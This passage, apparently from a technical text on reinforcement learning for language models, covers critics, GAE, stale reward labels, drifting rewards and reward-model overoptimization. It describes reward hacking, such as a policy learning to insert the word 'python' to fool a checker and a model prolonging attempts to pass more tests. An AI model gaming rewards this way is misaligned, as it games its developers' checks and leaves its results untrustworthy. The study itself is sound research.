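For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes only at the end. Developers normally set γ to 1. In that case, when n tokens remain after the current one, the final reward has weight λⁿ in the current token's advantage, and the critic's later estimates have a combined weight of 1 − λⁿ.

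| λ | Weight of final reward, 100 tokens to come | 1,000 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.999888 | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The value 0.95 is a common default from robot simulations and Atari games. In a long response, it makes an early token's advantage depend almost entirely on the critic.

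### Replacing the critic with a group average

When PPO first became standard for language models, developers trained a critic alongside the policy, typically a copy of the same model that outputs a single number. The critic is a second large network to train and run, and a badly fitted one may be worse than having no critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples K responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the K rewards.

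RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other K − 1 responses. If one of four responses is correct, its advantage is 1 under RLOO and 0.75 under GRPO, while each wrong response gets −0.33 under RLOO and −0.25 under GRPO. A baseline should not depend on the response's own reward. GRPO's average does, but this only multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K.

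Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, find that methods without a critic now dominate language-model training, and that nearly all methods use Monte Carlo returns. Critic-free methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so they penalise every token of a response that reasons correctly until its last step. The RLOO baseline, which is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, is also noisy. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, its standard error is 0.19 with eight responses and 0.13 with sixteen.

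These drawbacks grow with the length of the task. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model that operates a computer through a command line, sometimes making 300 or more tool calls per task. Its developers first tried GRPO. When all attempts at a hard task failed, the group provided no gradient. Each task needed several long runs, which left room for fewer distinct tasks, and every group had to wait for its slowest run. With GRPO, the model solved 51.7% of a benchmark's 89 tasks at both step 10 and step 20. PPO with a full-size critic, running each task once per step, reached 56.2% by step 10 and 64.0% by step 110. The GRPO figures cover only 20 steps, so its eventual score is unknown.

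### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

Bringing the critic back was not enough. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics using long chains of reasoning. With standard PPO, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward was unlikely to favour short responses because it came from a program that checked the final answer, so they looked for the cause in the critic and identified two faults.

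One problem was the critic's starting point. Developers commonly initialise the critic from a reward model, which learns to score only finished responses. The reward model gave unfinished responses lower scores the less complete they were, so the critic's estimates rose along the response. The resulting TD errors were mostly positive and added up to the largest advantages for the earliest tokens. Yuan and colleagues blame this pattern for the shorter answers. Part of the error would cancel because it acts as a baseline. The rest probably favours tokens that make the answer look closer to complete, because the critic rates the resulting prefix more highly.

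The other fault was that, at λ = 0.95, the critic's targets for early tokens contained almost none of the final reward, as the table above shows. Repeated updates could still carry the reward back through the critic's own estimates, as in the A-B-C example, but this would be slow over thousands of tokens.

Their method, VC-PPO, corrects each fault separately:

- Before training the policy, it freezes it, samples responses, and trains the critic on their actual final rewards.
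- During training, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ, such as 0.95, for the policy's advantages.

| Method (responses up to 8,000 tokens) | Accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The paper reports a headline improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but those two results appear to have used different length limits.

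Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used in the policy's advantages without adding bias. This is true of the −u(s_t) term in the error formula, but the later terms disappear only if λ = 1 or the critic is exact. But some bias may be worth accepting. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, a policy λ of 0.99 gave 41.9%, while a policy λ of 1 gave 29.4%. Venkatraman and colleagues likewise got higher rewards with 0.999888 than with 1 on reasoning puzzles, although they had only two runs per setting. They note that most earlier comparisons tested 1 against values so low that they removed the final reward almost completely.

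VAPO, a later method from an overlapping team, keeps the critic pretraining and adds several other changes, including a λ that depends on the length of the response. Its benefits have not always appeared in other groups' experiments. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used VAPO to train models on their own data. It averaged 37.6% on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 37.5% for PPO, and did worse than PPO with a 4-billion-parameter model.

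### Better critics for language models

Several 2026 papers measured how poor ordinary critics are. Wang and colleagues took responses from training, stopped each at nine points, and sampled 128 continuations from every point to estimate the true probability of success. They then tested how often the critic correctly predicted whether this probability would rise or fall from one point to the next. It did no better than chance, with 50.3% of its predictions correct at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

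Making the critic larger does not seem to help. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten runs per size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between runs. Shan and colleagues suggest that a network that outputs a value in a single pass cannot do enough sequential computation. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, there are value functions that no such network of fixed depth can compute, though this does not prove that the value functions for mathematical reasoning are among them.

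Their generative critic therefore writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the value of a half-finished answer depends on which policy will finish it. Without training, even GPT-5 estimated this value poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.129. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on actual outcomes reached 0.051. When choosing the most promising of eight possible next steps, the generative critic was right 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing. They estimate that the method takes about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as PPO.

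Wang and colleagues instead changed how the critic builds up its estimate. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V is the probability of eventual success, and Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new token a:

log-odds of V(s_{t+1}) − log-odds of V(s_t) = log [P(a | s_t, success) / P(a | s_t, failure)]

If V is 0.5 and the next token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, V rises to 0.67. In Tracking-Value PPO, the critic outputs one number per token, adds these numbers up, and converts the running total into a probability. With the policy held fixed, this critic predicted the direction of change 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. The difference is small, so the much larger gains in final accuracy are somewhat surprising.

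In *Start Classifying* (2026), the critic predicts a histogram over 101 possible values, and PPO uses its mean. The critic is trained to match a smooth distribution around the observed return. This method reduced the squared error in predicted success by 19%. A version with only two bins, success and failure, did not raise average accuracy, so classification alone does not explain the gain.

The table compares final scores on mathematics. The benchmarks differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row. The group method is GRPO, except in the third row, which uses a variant called DAPO.

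| Critic | Model | Group average | Earlier critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking-Value (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Tracking-Value (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| Categorical (*Start Classifying*) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Generative (Shan and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.9 |

The earlier critics did about as well as the group averages, which helps explain why so many developers dropped them. The evidence for the generative critic is the weakest because its score comes from one run, while the two scores beside it are each averages of three runs. The best of the three runs with the earlier critic from VC-PPO scored 51.2.

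A critic can also improve when it is given information the policy lacks. Venkatraman and colleagues gave theirs privileged information, such as the reference answer or the other responses in the group with their rewards. This information meets the condition for a baseline because it doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to write. The privileged critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary one in all four comparisons. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the privileged critic is given the completed grid, while an ordinary critic has to work out much of the solution to judge whether a move was right.

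TETHER is designed for cases without a reliable critic. It uses a weighted average of the critic's estimate and the RLOO baseline. The weight on the critic starts at zero and then depends on how well the critic helped predict rewards in earlier batches. TETHER did better than the critic alone on all four tasks tested, but worse than the plain group average in Sudoku.

*T1*'s developers gave their critic a head start. They trained it for one pass over an earlier set of 14,601 tasks, then carried its weights into the main run. They tracked its explained variance,

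1 − Var(G − V̂)/Var(G)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic no better than a constant. With the warm-up, it settled between 0.71 and 0.86. A critic without it started at −33.6, which means that subtracting its estimates made the variance almost 35 times as large. The two runs also used different rewards and tasks, so the warm-up may not account for the whole difference.

Most of these experiments used λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline and its errors cancel on average, so a better critic should help mainly by making updates less noisy. This complicates one explanation in *Start Classifying*, that its categorical critic helps by balancing the advantages of right and wrong answers. On one exam, the ordinary critic was too optimistic, so wrong answers had an average advantage of −0.60 and right answers only +0.23. The categorical critic gave about −0.46 and +0.46. But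 the imbalance does not bias the average update, and balanced advantages don't show that a critic is accurate. On a problem solved 30% of the time, a perfect critic would give wrong answers −0.3 and right answers +0.7. The imbalance could still matter in practice, because PPO limits the size of each policy change and rescales advantages within a batch, so the errors don't cancel exactly. *Start Classifying* does not claim that balance is the only cause of the improvement.

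### Does a baseline prevent reward hacking?

Shan and colleagues make a stronger claim for critics, that value modelling resists reward hacking because a baseline does not change the objective in expectation. They mean the hacking that can occur when a system rewards each step of reasoning with a score from a second model, and the policy learns to write steps that score well without being right. Their experiments scored answers for correctness and did not test the claim, but the GAE error formula shows when it holds.

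Suppose a confident phrase has no effect on the final reward, but the critic overrates the response by 0.5 for the next 100 tokens. The token that introduces the phrase then gains an undeserved advantage of 0.5 × (1 − λ¹⁰⁰):

| How training uses the critic's estimate | Undeserved advantage |
|---|---|
| GAE with λ = 1 | 0 |
| GAE with λ = 0.999888 | 0.006 |
| GAE with λ = 0.99 | 0.32 |
| GAE with λ = 0.95 | 0.497 |
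| As a reward on each of the 100 tokens | 50 |

The claim is therefore right at λ = 1, which Shan and colleagues used, and nearly right just below it. It fails at the values of λ that VC-PPO recommends for the policy, where the phrase gets most of the gain it would get at λ = 0. That gain may not last, because a critic that keeps training on final rewards will lower its estimate once enough responses containing the phrase have failed, whereas a fixed scoring model would keep rewarding the phrase.

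The protection also covers only the critic's own errors. Let R̂ be the learned reward for a whole response, R the true reward, and e the difference. At λ = 1, the average update follows

∇E[R̂] = ∇E[R] + ∇E[e]

V̂ does not appear, so no critic, not even a perfect one, can remove the last term.

A more accurate critic can even make the problem worse. The checker described earlier accepted any answer containing the word "python". If a model solves 20% of its problems and seldom writes that word, a perfect critic gives a value of about 0.2 before the word and 1 after it. At λ = 0, the word gets an advantage of about 0.8, and the tokens after it get 0. This concentrates the credit on the token that makes the checker accept wrong answers, so the policy learns to write it sooner than it would from a noisier signal.

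*T1* reports both limits in trials with a 27-billion-parameter model. Speeding up the critic's learning raised its explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that better value predictions cannot reveal progress that the reward doesn't measure. They then rewarded the number of tests passed, and the smaller model began to prolong its attempts without limit to pass more of them. For the full-size model, they removed tasks with tests that were easy to exploit, kept the reward scale fixed, and monitored the number of turns, none of which relies on the critic.

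## Learning from a target that keeps moving

So far we have assumed that the learned reward r̂ stays fixed while the critic learns from it. In the standard loop, developers keep refitting r̂ to new comparisons, so a critic that has nearly converged on one version of the reward has to learn the values for a new one. Suppose for now that each refit makes r̂ more accurate. The critic and the policy still need time to adjust, and until they do, the agent acts on values learned from an earlier version of the reward.

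### Three kinds of movement

The TD target r̂(s,a) + γV̂(s′) can change for three reasons:

- The policy changes. In the A-B-C example, B is worth 0.9 to an agent that always moves on and 0.82 to one that stays half the time. A critic that was right about the old policy is wrong about the new one, although no reward has changed.
- The critic's own estimates change. Each update at one state alters the targets of the states before it. This happens even with a fixed policy and a fixed reward.
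- Developers refit r̂. This can change the reward term for every state and action at once.

The first two occur in every actor-critic system. The third occurs when the reward is learned, and it triggers the other two. A new r̂ changes the critic's targets, the new values change the policy, and the next refit uses clips of the policy's new behaviour.

A refit can also move the target without adding any information about what people want. Comparisons leave an additive constant in r̂ undetermined, so the constant can change from one fit to the next unless developers rescale r̂. If the new fit is higher by c on every step, every value in an unending task has to rise by c/(1 − γ), which is 10c at γ = 0.9.

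Just after a refit, TD errors understate how wrong the critic's values are. If the critic had converged on the old reward, its average TD error on each step equals the change in r̂ for that step. If r̂ rises by 0.01 on every step, the average TD error is 0.01, but the values are off by as much as 0.1.

### How far the critic falls behind

Let one sweep be an update of every state with α = 1, and suppose r̂ shifts by at most δ for any state and action between sweeps. The exact values under r̂ then shift by at most δ/(1 − γ), by the same sum that bounded the effect of a reward error. Write xₖ for the critic's largest error after sweep k, measured against the exact values for the current r̂. The targets in that sweep contain the previous estimates multiplied by γ, so

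xₖ ≤ γ[xₖ₋₁ + δ/(1 − γ)]

When the error has stopped growing, xₖ and xₖ₋₁ are equal, and solving for them gives

x ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the lag can reach 0.9, which equals the value of moving on from B. At γ = 0.99 it can reach 99. With rewards of at most 1, values at that γ are at most 100, so the lag can be nearly as large as any value the critic has to learn.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a lasting change in reward changes the value by 1/(1 − γ) times as much. The other appears because TD takes roughly 1/(1 − γ) sweeps to catch up. The bound is exact for an agent that always stays in B while r̂ for staying rises by 0.01 per sweep. Its critic ends up 0.9 too low. Smaller steps increase the lag, and with α = 0.1 the same critic ends up 9.9 too low.

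The argument also applies when the policy changes. If the exact values shift by at most m per sweep, for any reason, the lag is at most γm/(1 − γ), which is 9m at γ = 0.9. The bound also holds for Q-learning, because taking a maximum over actions cannot increase the largest error.

In practice, refitting changes r̂ in jumps. If r̂ for staying rises by 0.1 every ten sweeps instead of 0.01 every sweep, the average lag is still 0.9, but the lag falls from 1.38 after the first sweep on a new reward to 0.54 after the tenth. Judges therefore see behaviour that better reflects the current r̂ when their clips come from late in the interval.

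### Correcting the reward for staying

In the worked example, r̂ gave 0.2 for staying in B, and Q-learning settled at a value of 2 for staying and 0.9 for moving on. Now suppose that new comparisons correct the 0.2 to 0, so that r̂ is exact everywhere. The next target for staying is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and later sweeps continue from there:

| Sweeps since the correction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
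|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q̂(B, stay) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Q̂(B, move on) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The critic's estimate for staying remains the higher one until the eighth sweep, so the agent keeps earning nothing up to that point, even though its reward function contains no error. The false reward now affects the estimates only through the bootstrapped term, which uses each estimate for staying to compute the next.

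At a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.99, so the preference for staying takes 80 updates to reverse. The preference forms much faster, since six updates with the false reward raise the value of staying from the correct 0.81 to above 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the inflated value is 20 instead of 2, and it takes 300 full sweeps to reverse the preference.

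Decisions with a wider margin recover sooner. If A has the second exit described earlier, with a true reward of 1.5, the estimate for going from A to B drops below it, to 1.46, on the third sweep. An agent in A then correctly takes the exit, while an agent in B still stays.

The opposite error can last longer. If r̂ had been too low for leaving B, the agent would seldom leave, and a learner that uses only fresh experience would have few chances to apply the corrected reward. A replay buffer helps because it still contains earlier transitions out of B, provided that their rewards have been updated to match the corrected r̂.

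### Stale labels in the replay buffer

A replay buffer normally stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. With a learned reward, the stored reward is the output of r̂ when the step was saved. Refitting r̂ makes that value out of date, but the critic keeps training on it.

Suppose a fraction p of the samples of "stay in B" still have the old reward of 0.2 and the rest have the correct reward of 0. The average reward for staying is then 0.2p, so the value of staying forever falls towards 2p instead of 0.

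| Share of stale labels | Value of staying falls towards | Sweep at which moving on looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 12 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 15 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 24 |
| 50% | 1.0 | never |

Above 45%, the preference never reverses, because 2p then exceeds 0.9. In practice the share falls as new experience comes in, but this can be slow. If the buffer holds 10,000 stays with the old label and deletes nothing, the agent must add about 12,200 correctly labelled ones to bring the share down to 45%.

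Christiano and colleagues avoided stale labels by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from recent behaviour and then discard it, but this takes far more interaction with the environment. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps the buffer and, after each refit, uses the new r̂ to recompute the reward of every step in it. The agent learns with Soft Actor-Critic and begins with 10,000 steps of exploration, during which it earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips a teacher sees are varied. Apart from this exploration and the relabelling, training follows the standard loop.

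In most experiments the teacher was a program whose answers followed the known true reward. On three simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons did as well as Soft Actor-Critic trained directly on the true reward. An on-policy version of the 2017 method, built on PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with more comparisons.

To find out which parts mattered, Lee and colleagues added them one at a time on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, with ten runs per version. Relabelling improved performance significantly. The exploration phase sped up learning and improved the final result. The relabelling result is direct evidence that stale labels harm performance, but it comes from one task and a teacher that never made mistakes.

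*B-Pref*, a benchmark paper by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), gave the on-policy method the same exploration phase and way of choosing clips as PEBBLE. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, with the largest gains in robotic manipulation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, since Soft Actor-Critic and PPO differ in many other ways.

### What relabelling leaves in the weights

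Relabelling corrects r̂ in the stored data, but the other term in the target, γV̂(s′), comes from the critic's weights. PEBBLE's published procedure resets the critic once, after the exploration phase. After each later refit of the reward, the critic and the policy keep the weights they learned from the previous reward. In the A-B-C example, relabelling the whole buffer leaves no stale labels, but the agent still needs eight sweeps.

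A separate policy network can add further delay. If the critic is correct, the policy-gradient rule described earlier gives an average update towards moving on of p(1 − p) × 0.09, where p is the current probability of moving on. This is 0.0225 at p = 0.5, but about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01, because the agent rarely tries the better action. Soft Actor-Critic reduces this problem by rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random.

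The direct remedy is to reset the critic. If every estimate in A-B-C returns to 0 and the labels are correct, the first sweep sets the value of leaving C to 1, and the second raises the value of moving on from B to 0.9, while the value of staying remains 0. The estimates then rank the two actions at B correctly after two sweeps instead of eight. But the reset also erases the correct estimates for A and C. In a large problem, relearning such estimates could take longer than unlearning one false value.

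*Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2023) proposes a partial reset. The critic is the sum of a permanent and a transient value function. The transient part learns quickly from TD errors. When the task changes, the permanent part takes a small step towards the current total, and the transient part returns to zero. In its basic form, the method requires a signal that the task has changed, which developers can provide here because they know when they refit r̂.

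For tables of values, a fixed policy and tasks drawn at random from a fixed set, the permanent part provably converges to the average value function over the tasks. Successive versions of r̂ differ from such tasks because each new version replaces the old one for good, so there is less reason to keep values learned from the old one. Suppose always staying is worth 2 under the false reward and 0 under the correct one, and the permanent part has settled halfway between them. After a reset, the total starts at 1 and drops below 0.9 on the second sweep. This is much better than starting at 2, but the discarded reward still affects the starting point.

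### Target networks and separate learning speeds

Most deep Q-learning and off-policy actor-critic systems compute V̂(s′) with a target network, which is a delayed copy of the critic. Some overwrite the copy at fixed intervals, and others move it a small fraction of the way towards the current weights after every update. Soft Actor-Critic uses a target network, and so does PEBBLE, which is built on it. The target network slows the changes in the target that come from the critic's own estimates, so the critic fits nearly fixed targets between updates to the copy.

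Holding the target network fixed between copies slows the critic's response to a new reward. If the critic fits its targets completely between copies, each interval has the same effect as one sweep. The correction in A-B-C then reverses the preference on the eighth fit, after seven copies. In a system that copies every 200 episodes, this takes about 1,400 episodes, however fast the critic learns between copies.

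Two-timescale methods directly control how fast each component learns. In the classical analysis of actor-critic learning, the policy's step size shrinks relative to the critic's until their ratio approaches zero. The policy is then effectively fixed while the critic learns, so the critic's estimates stay close to the correct values for the current policy.

A learned reward adds a third process, and the lag bound implies that it should be the slowest. To keep the critic's lag below 0.09, the gap between the two actions in B, r̂ may shift by at most 0.001 per sweep at γ = 0.9 and by about 0.000009 at γ = 0.99. Developers can approximate this slow change by running many critic updates between refits, but a known error in r̂ then stays in use for longer.

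### Choosing a step size for a drifting reward

With noisy rewards, a larger step size is not always better. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, bounds the total squared error of a learner whose target drifts. Applied to TD with a table of values, α as the step size and independent noise in each round, the bound over T rounds is

x₁²/[α(1 − γ)] + ασ²T/{(1 − γ)[2 − α(1 − γ)]} + W/[α²(1 − γ)²]

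Here x₁ is the starting error, σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the noise in one update, and W is the sum of the squared changes in the exact values. The errors here are averages over states, whereas x in the lag bound was the largest error in any state. The first term comes from the starting error, the second from noise, and the third from lag. Raising α reduces the first and third but increases the second.

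When the reward drifts steadily, the last term agrees with the lag bound. A change in the reward can cause a change in value 1/(1 − γ) times as large, and the square root of the last term multiplies that value change by 1/(1 − γ) again.

If the learner starts with the correct values, a step size that balances the noise and the lag is

α = {2W/[(1 − γ)σ²T]}^(1/3)

With γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and values that move by 0.01 per round, this gives an α of about 0.13. If the values move ten times more slowly, α is about 0.027. By contrast, the convergence proof for Q-learning requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, and a learner that does this eventually cannot keep up with a reward that keeps changing.

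Khodadadian also proves that in a simple one-dimensional model with Gaussian noise, over a certain range of drift, no method can beat this tuned learner by more than a constant factor, even if it can see future observations. The upper and lower limits in the proof differ by a factor of more than 8,000. Since nobody knows W and σ in advance, a further method runs several learners at step sizes of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and gives more weight to those that have been more accurate. To score them, it needs extra unbiased samples of the current true values, which in practice means a simulator.

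The TD result assumes a fixed policy, a simulator that can sample from every state, and a sequence of rewards chosen before learning begins. The last assumption excludes the standard loop, in which the next r̂ depends on what the agent did under the current one. The paper extends the analysis to two linked learners with separate step sizes, but only for linear updates and under further conditions.

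### When a network stops being able to learn

The results so far assume that the critic learns each new target as easily as the first, but neural networks often do not. After long training on changing targets, a network can become slower to fit new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. One cause is that some units start to output zero on every input, so no gradient reaches them and they stop learning. Another is that weights grow large, so updates of the usual size change the network's behaviour less.

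In a 2024 experiment, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an image classifier on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a linear model achieves. The later tasks were no harder, so the decline came from changes in the network. Restarting a small number of little-used units throughout training prevented most of the decline.

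Reinforcement learning agents show a related problem. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues found that agents can fit their earliest experience so closely that they learn poorly from later experience. Periodically resetting part or all of the agents' networks, while keeping the replay buffer, improved performance. With a learned reward, such a reset could both restore plasticity and remove values learned from the discarded reward. But these experiments changed the tasks or the data, not a learned reward, so it is uncertain how much plasticity a critic loses over the few dozen times the reward is refit in a typical preference-learning run.

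### Shaping terms that change during training

A changing reward need not change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping with a fixed potential leaves the best policy as it was, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may also change during training. For a move from s, which the agent reached at time t, to s′, which it reaches at time t′, the added reward is

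F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

For the potential terms to cancel as they do with a fixed potential, each state's potential must keep the value it had when the agent arrived there. The next step then subtracts the same Φ(s′,t′) that the current step added. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one is not equivalent to a set of starting Q-values, because starting values cannot account for later changes.

One experiment tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the shaping never settled. In another version, the potentials favoured squares further from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, Q-learning found the shortest route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping.

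In a second test, two agents had to coordinate. Without shaping, they learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. With random shaping, they found it more often because they explored differently. They never settled on a joint policy that either agent could improve by changing its own actions.

The maze is an easier test than it looks because the random potentials always came from the same distribution. Each square's average potential was therefore constant, and a small step size could average out the noise. A potential that drifts in one direction is harder to learn from. Suppose a critic in A-B-C has converged, and the potential of B then rises by 0.2. If we leave out the Φ(B) term that both actions share, the next sweep gives staying a value of 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.99 and moving on a value of 0.9. For one sweep the agent prefers to stay, and then it recovers. If the potential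 rises by 0.2 before every sweep, the agent never recovers, even though the best policy stays the same.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites the theorem to explain why a potential can keep improving throughout training without biasing the result. But the theorem does not cover every changing potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 scheme for turning any extra reward into a potential that depends on the action as well as the state and time. Later work showed that this scheme can change the best policy.

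A replay buffer adds another difficulty, because its stored reward labels can become stale. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three agents with QMIX, an off-policy method that combines the agents' Q-values into one value for the team. A small language model converted an operator's instruction, such as to avoid collisions, into weights for five features of the state. The weighted sum of these features was the potential used to compute the shaping reward, which was only about 5% of the size of the base reward.

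In one version, the language model issued new weights before every episode. They varied because the instructions changed and because the model's answers to the same instruction were slightly random. A second version smoothed the weights, moving them 20% of the way towards each new answer. A third held them fixed for long phases. The table gives mean success over five runs:

| Shaping | Covering landmarks | Gathering food together | StarCraft battle |
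|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| Fixed within phases | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |

On the landmark task, frequent changes to the shaping lowered success by 59 points, and all five runs collapsed. On the food task, the team almost never succeeded without shaping, and even unstable shaping helped a lot. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on how well the team does without shaping, but there was only one task of each kind, so any other difference between the tasks could be responsible.

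A shaping term of 5% of the base reward can matter because an agent chooses actions by comparing their values, and the differences may be smaller than the shaping term. In A-B-C, the values of the two actions in B differ by 0.09. On the landmark task, the base reward averaged about −1.3 per step, so 5% of it is about 0.06 in size. In a trained team, the mean Q-margin, a measure of how far an agent's preferred action is ahead of the alternatives in value, was 0.027. The 0.06 and 0.027 are only roughly comparable because QMIX transforms each agent's values before combining them.

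It is less clear why the collapse happened. Keddouri and colleagues name four possible mechanisms, which they did not test separately: shaping terms that no longer cancel, stale labels in a buffer of 5,000 episodes, a reward that changes faster than the critic can adapt, and unstable TD targets.

The first explanation seems the weakest, because the weights changed only between episodes. Within an episode the terms still cancel, apart from the potential of the final state, which must be zero for the guarantee to hold. Stale labels are a more plausible cause. They would do no lasting harm if every transition had the same mix of old and new weights, since an average of several potentials is also a potential. But a team behaves differently early and late in training, so the mix varies between transitions, and the terms that don't cancel can favour some actions over others. None of the four versions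 stored the five features with each step, which would have let the researchers relabel the buffer, as PEBBLE does, and measure how much of the damage came from stale labels.

Two other results suggest that the size of the effect depends on the learner. When VDN, a simpler method, replaced QMIX on the landmark task, it scored 75.2% with new weights every episode and 80.0% without shaping, and this difference is well within the variation between runs. In single runs with different amounts of smoothing, final success was 42% when the weights moved 10% of the way towards each new answer, 86% at 20%, 57.5% at 30% and 85% at 50%. If slower change were all that mattered, 10% should have done better than 50%. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods that adapt the reward during training and describes the relation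 between the rate of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

In a last test, Keddouri and colleagues took a landmark team that succeeded 80% of the time, changed the weights to suit one of three new instructions, and trained it for 5,000 more episodes with those weights fixed. Success fell to 0.5% or less for all three. A conflict between the old and new goals does not explain the drop, because the weights changed only once and a fixed potential should leave the best policy unchanged. Resuming training may itself have caused some of the damage, but the study includes no run that resumed with the old weights.

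## Why a policy finds the errors of a fixed learned reward

Training on a fixed learned reward r̂ tends to move the policy towards behaviour that r̂ scores too highly. Keeping r̂ fixed avoids stale labels and lagging critics and gives TD learning one reward to converge on, but the behaviour that r̂ has to score still changes during training.

### Selection favours overrated behaviour

A policy trained on r̂ = r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the error, can increase its learned reward by raising either term, just as it can gain from a critic's overestimates. The average error on the behaviour it chooses therefore ends up higher than the average error on the data used to fit r̂. In a task with many steps, the same argument applies to the discounted sum of errors along a path.

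The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare two reward models. The first gives every response a random error that is independent of its true reward and also has standard deviation 1. The second is exactly right except on one response in a thousand, which has a flaw that makes its true reward −2 but which the model scores at 6. The second model's average error over all responses is only 0.008.

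| Responses to choose from | Random errors: learned reward | Random errors: true reward | Rare flaw: learned reward | Rare flaw: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.84 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.99 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 6.00 | −2.00 |

If the learned reward has random errors, half of the apparent gain is error, but the true reward keeps rising as the policy chooses among more responses. If the learned reward has a rare flaw instead, choosing among 100 responses works better than it does with random errors, but choosing among 1,000 eliminates the whole gain because 63% of such sets contain a flawed response.

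This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways this can happen. The random errors are an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selection picks up noise along with quality. For independent normal errors, the real share of the apparent gain is Var(r)/[Var(r) + Var(e)], which is one half here. The rare flaw is closer to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches behaviour where the usual relation between proxy and true reward no longer holds. Of the two, only extremal Goodhart makes the true reward fall.

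A short calculation shows when the fall begins. KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀. It is the average, over responses y that π writes, of log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. For a given KL divergence, the policy with the highest learned reward multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(ηr̂) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger η means stronger optimisation. As η rises, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with r̂, so

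- the average error changes at the rate Var(e) + Cov(e,r)
- the average true reward changes at the rate Var(r) + Cov(e,r)

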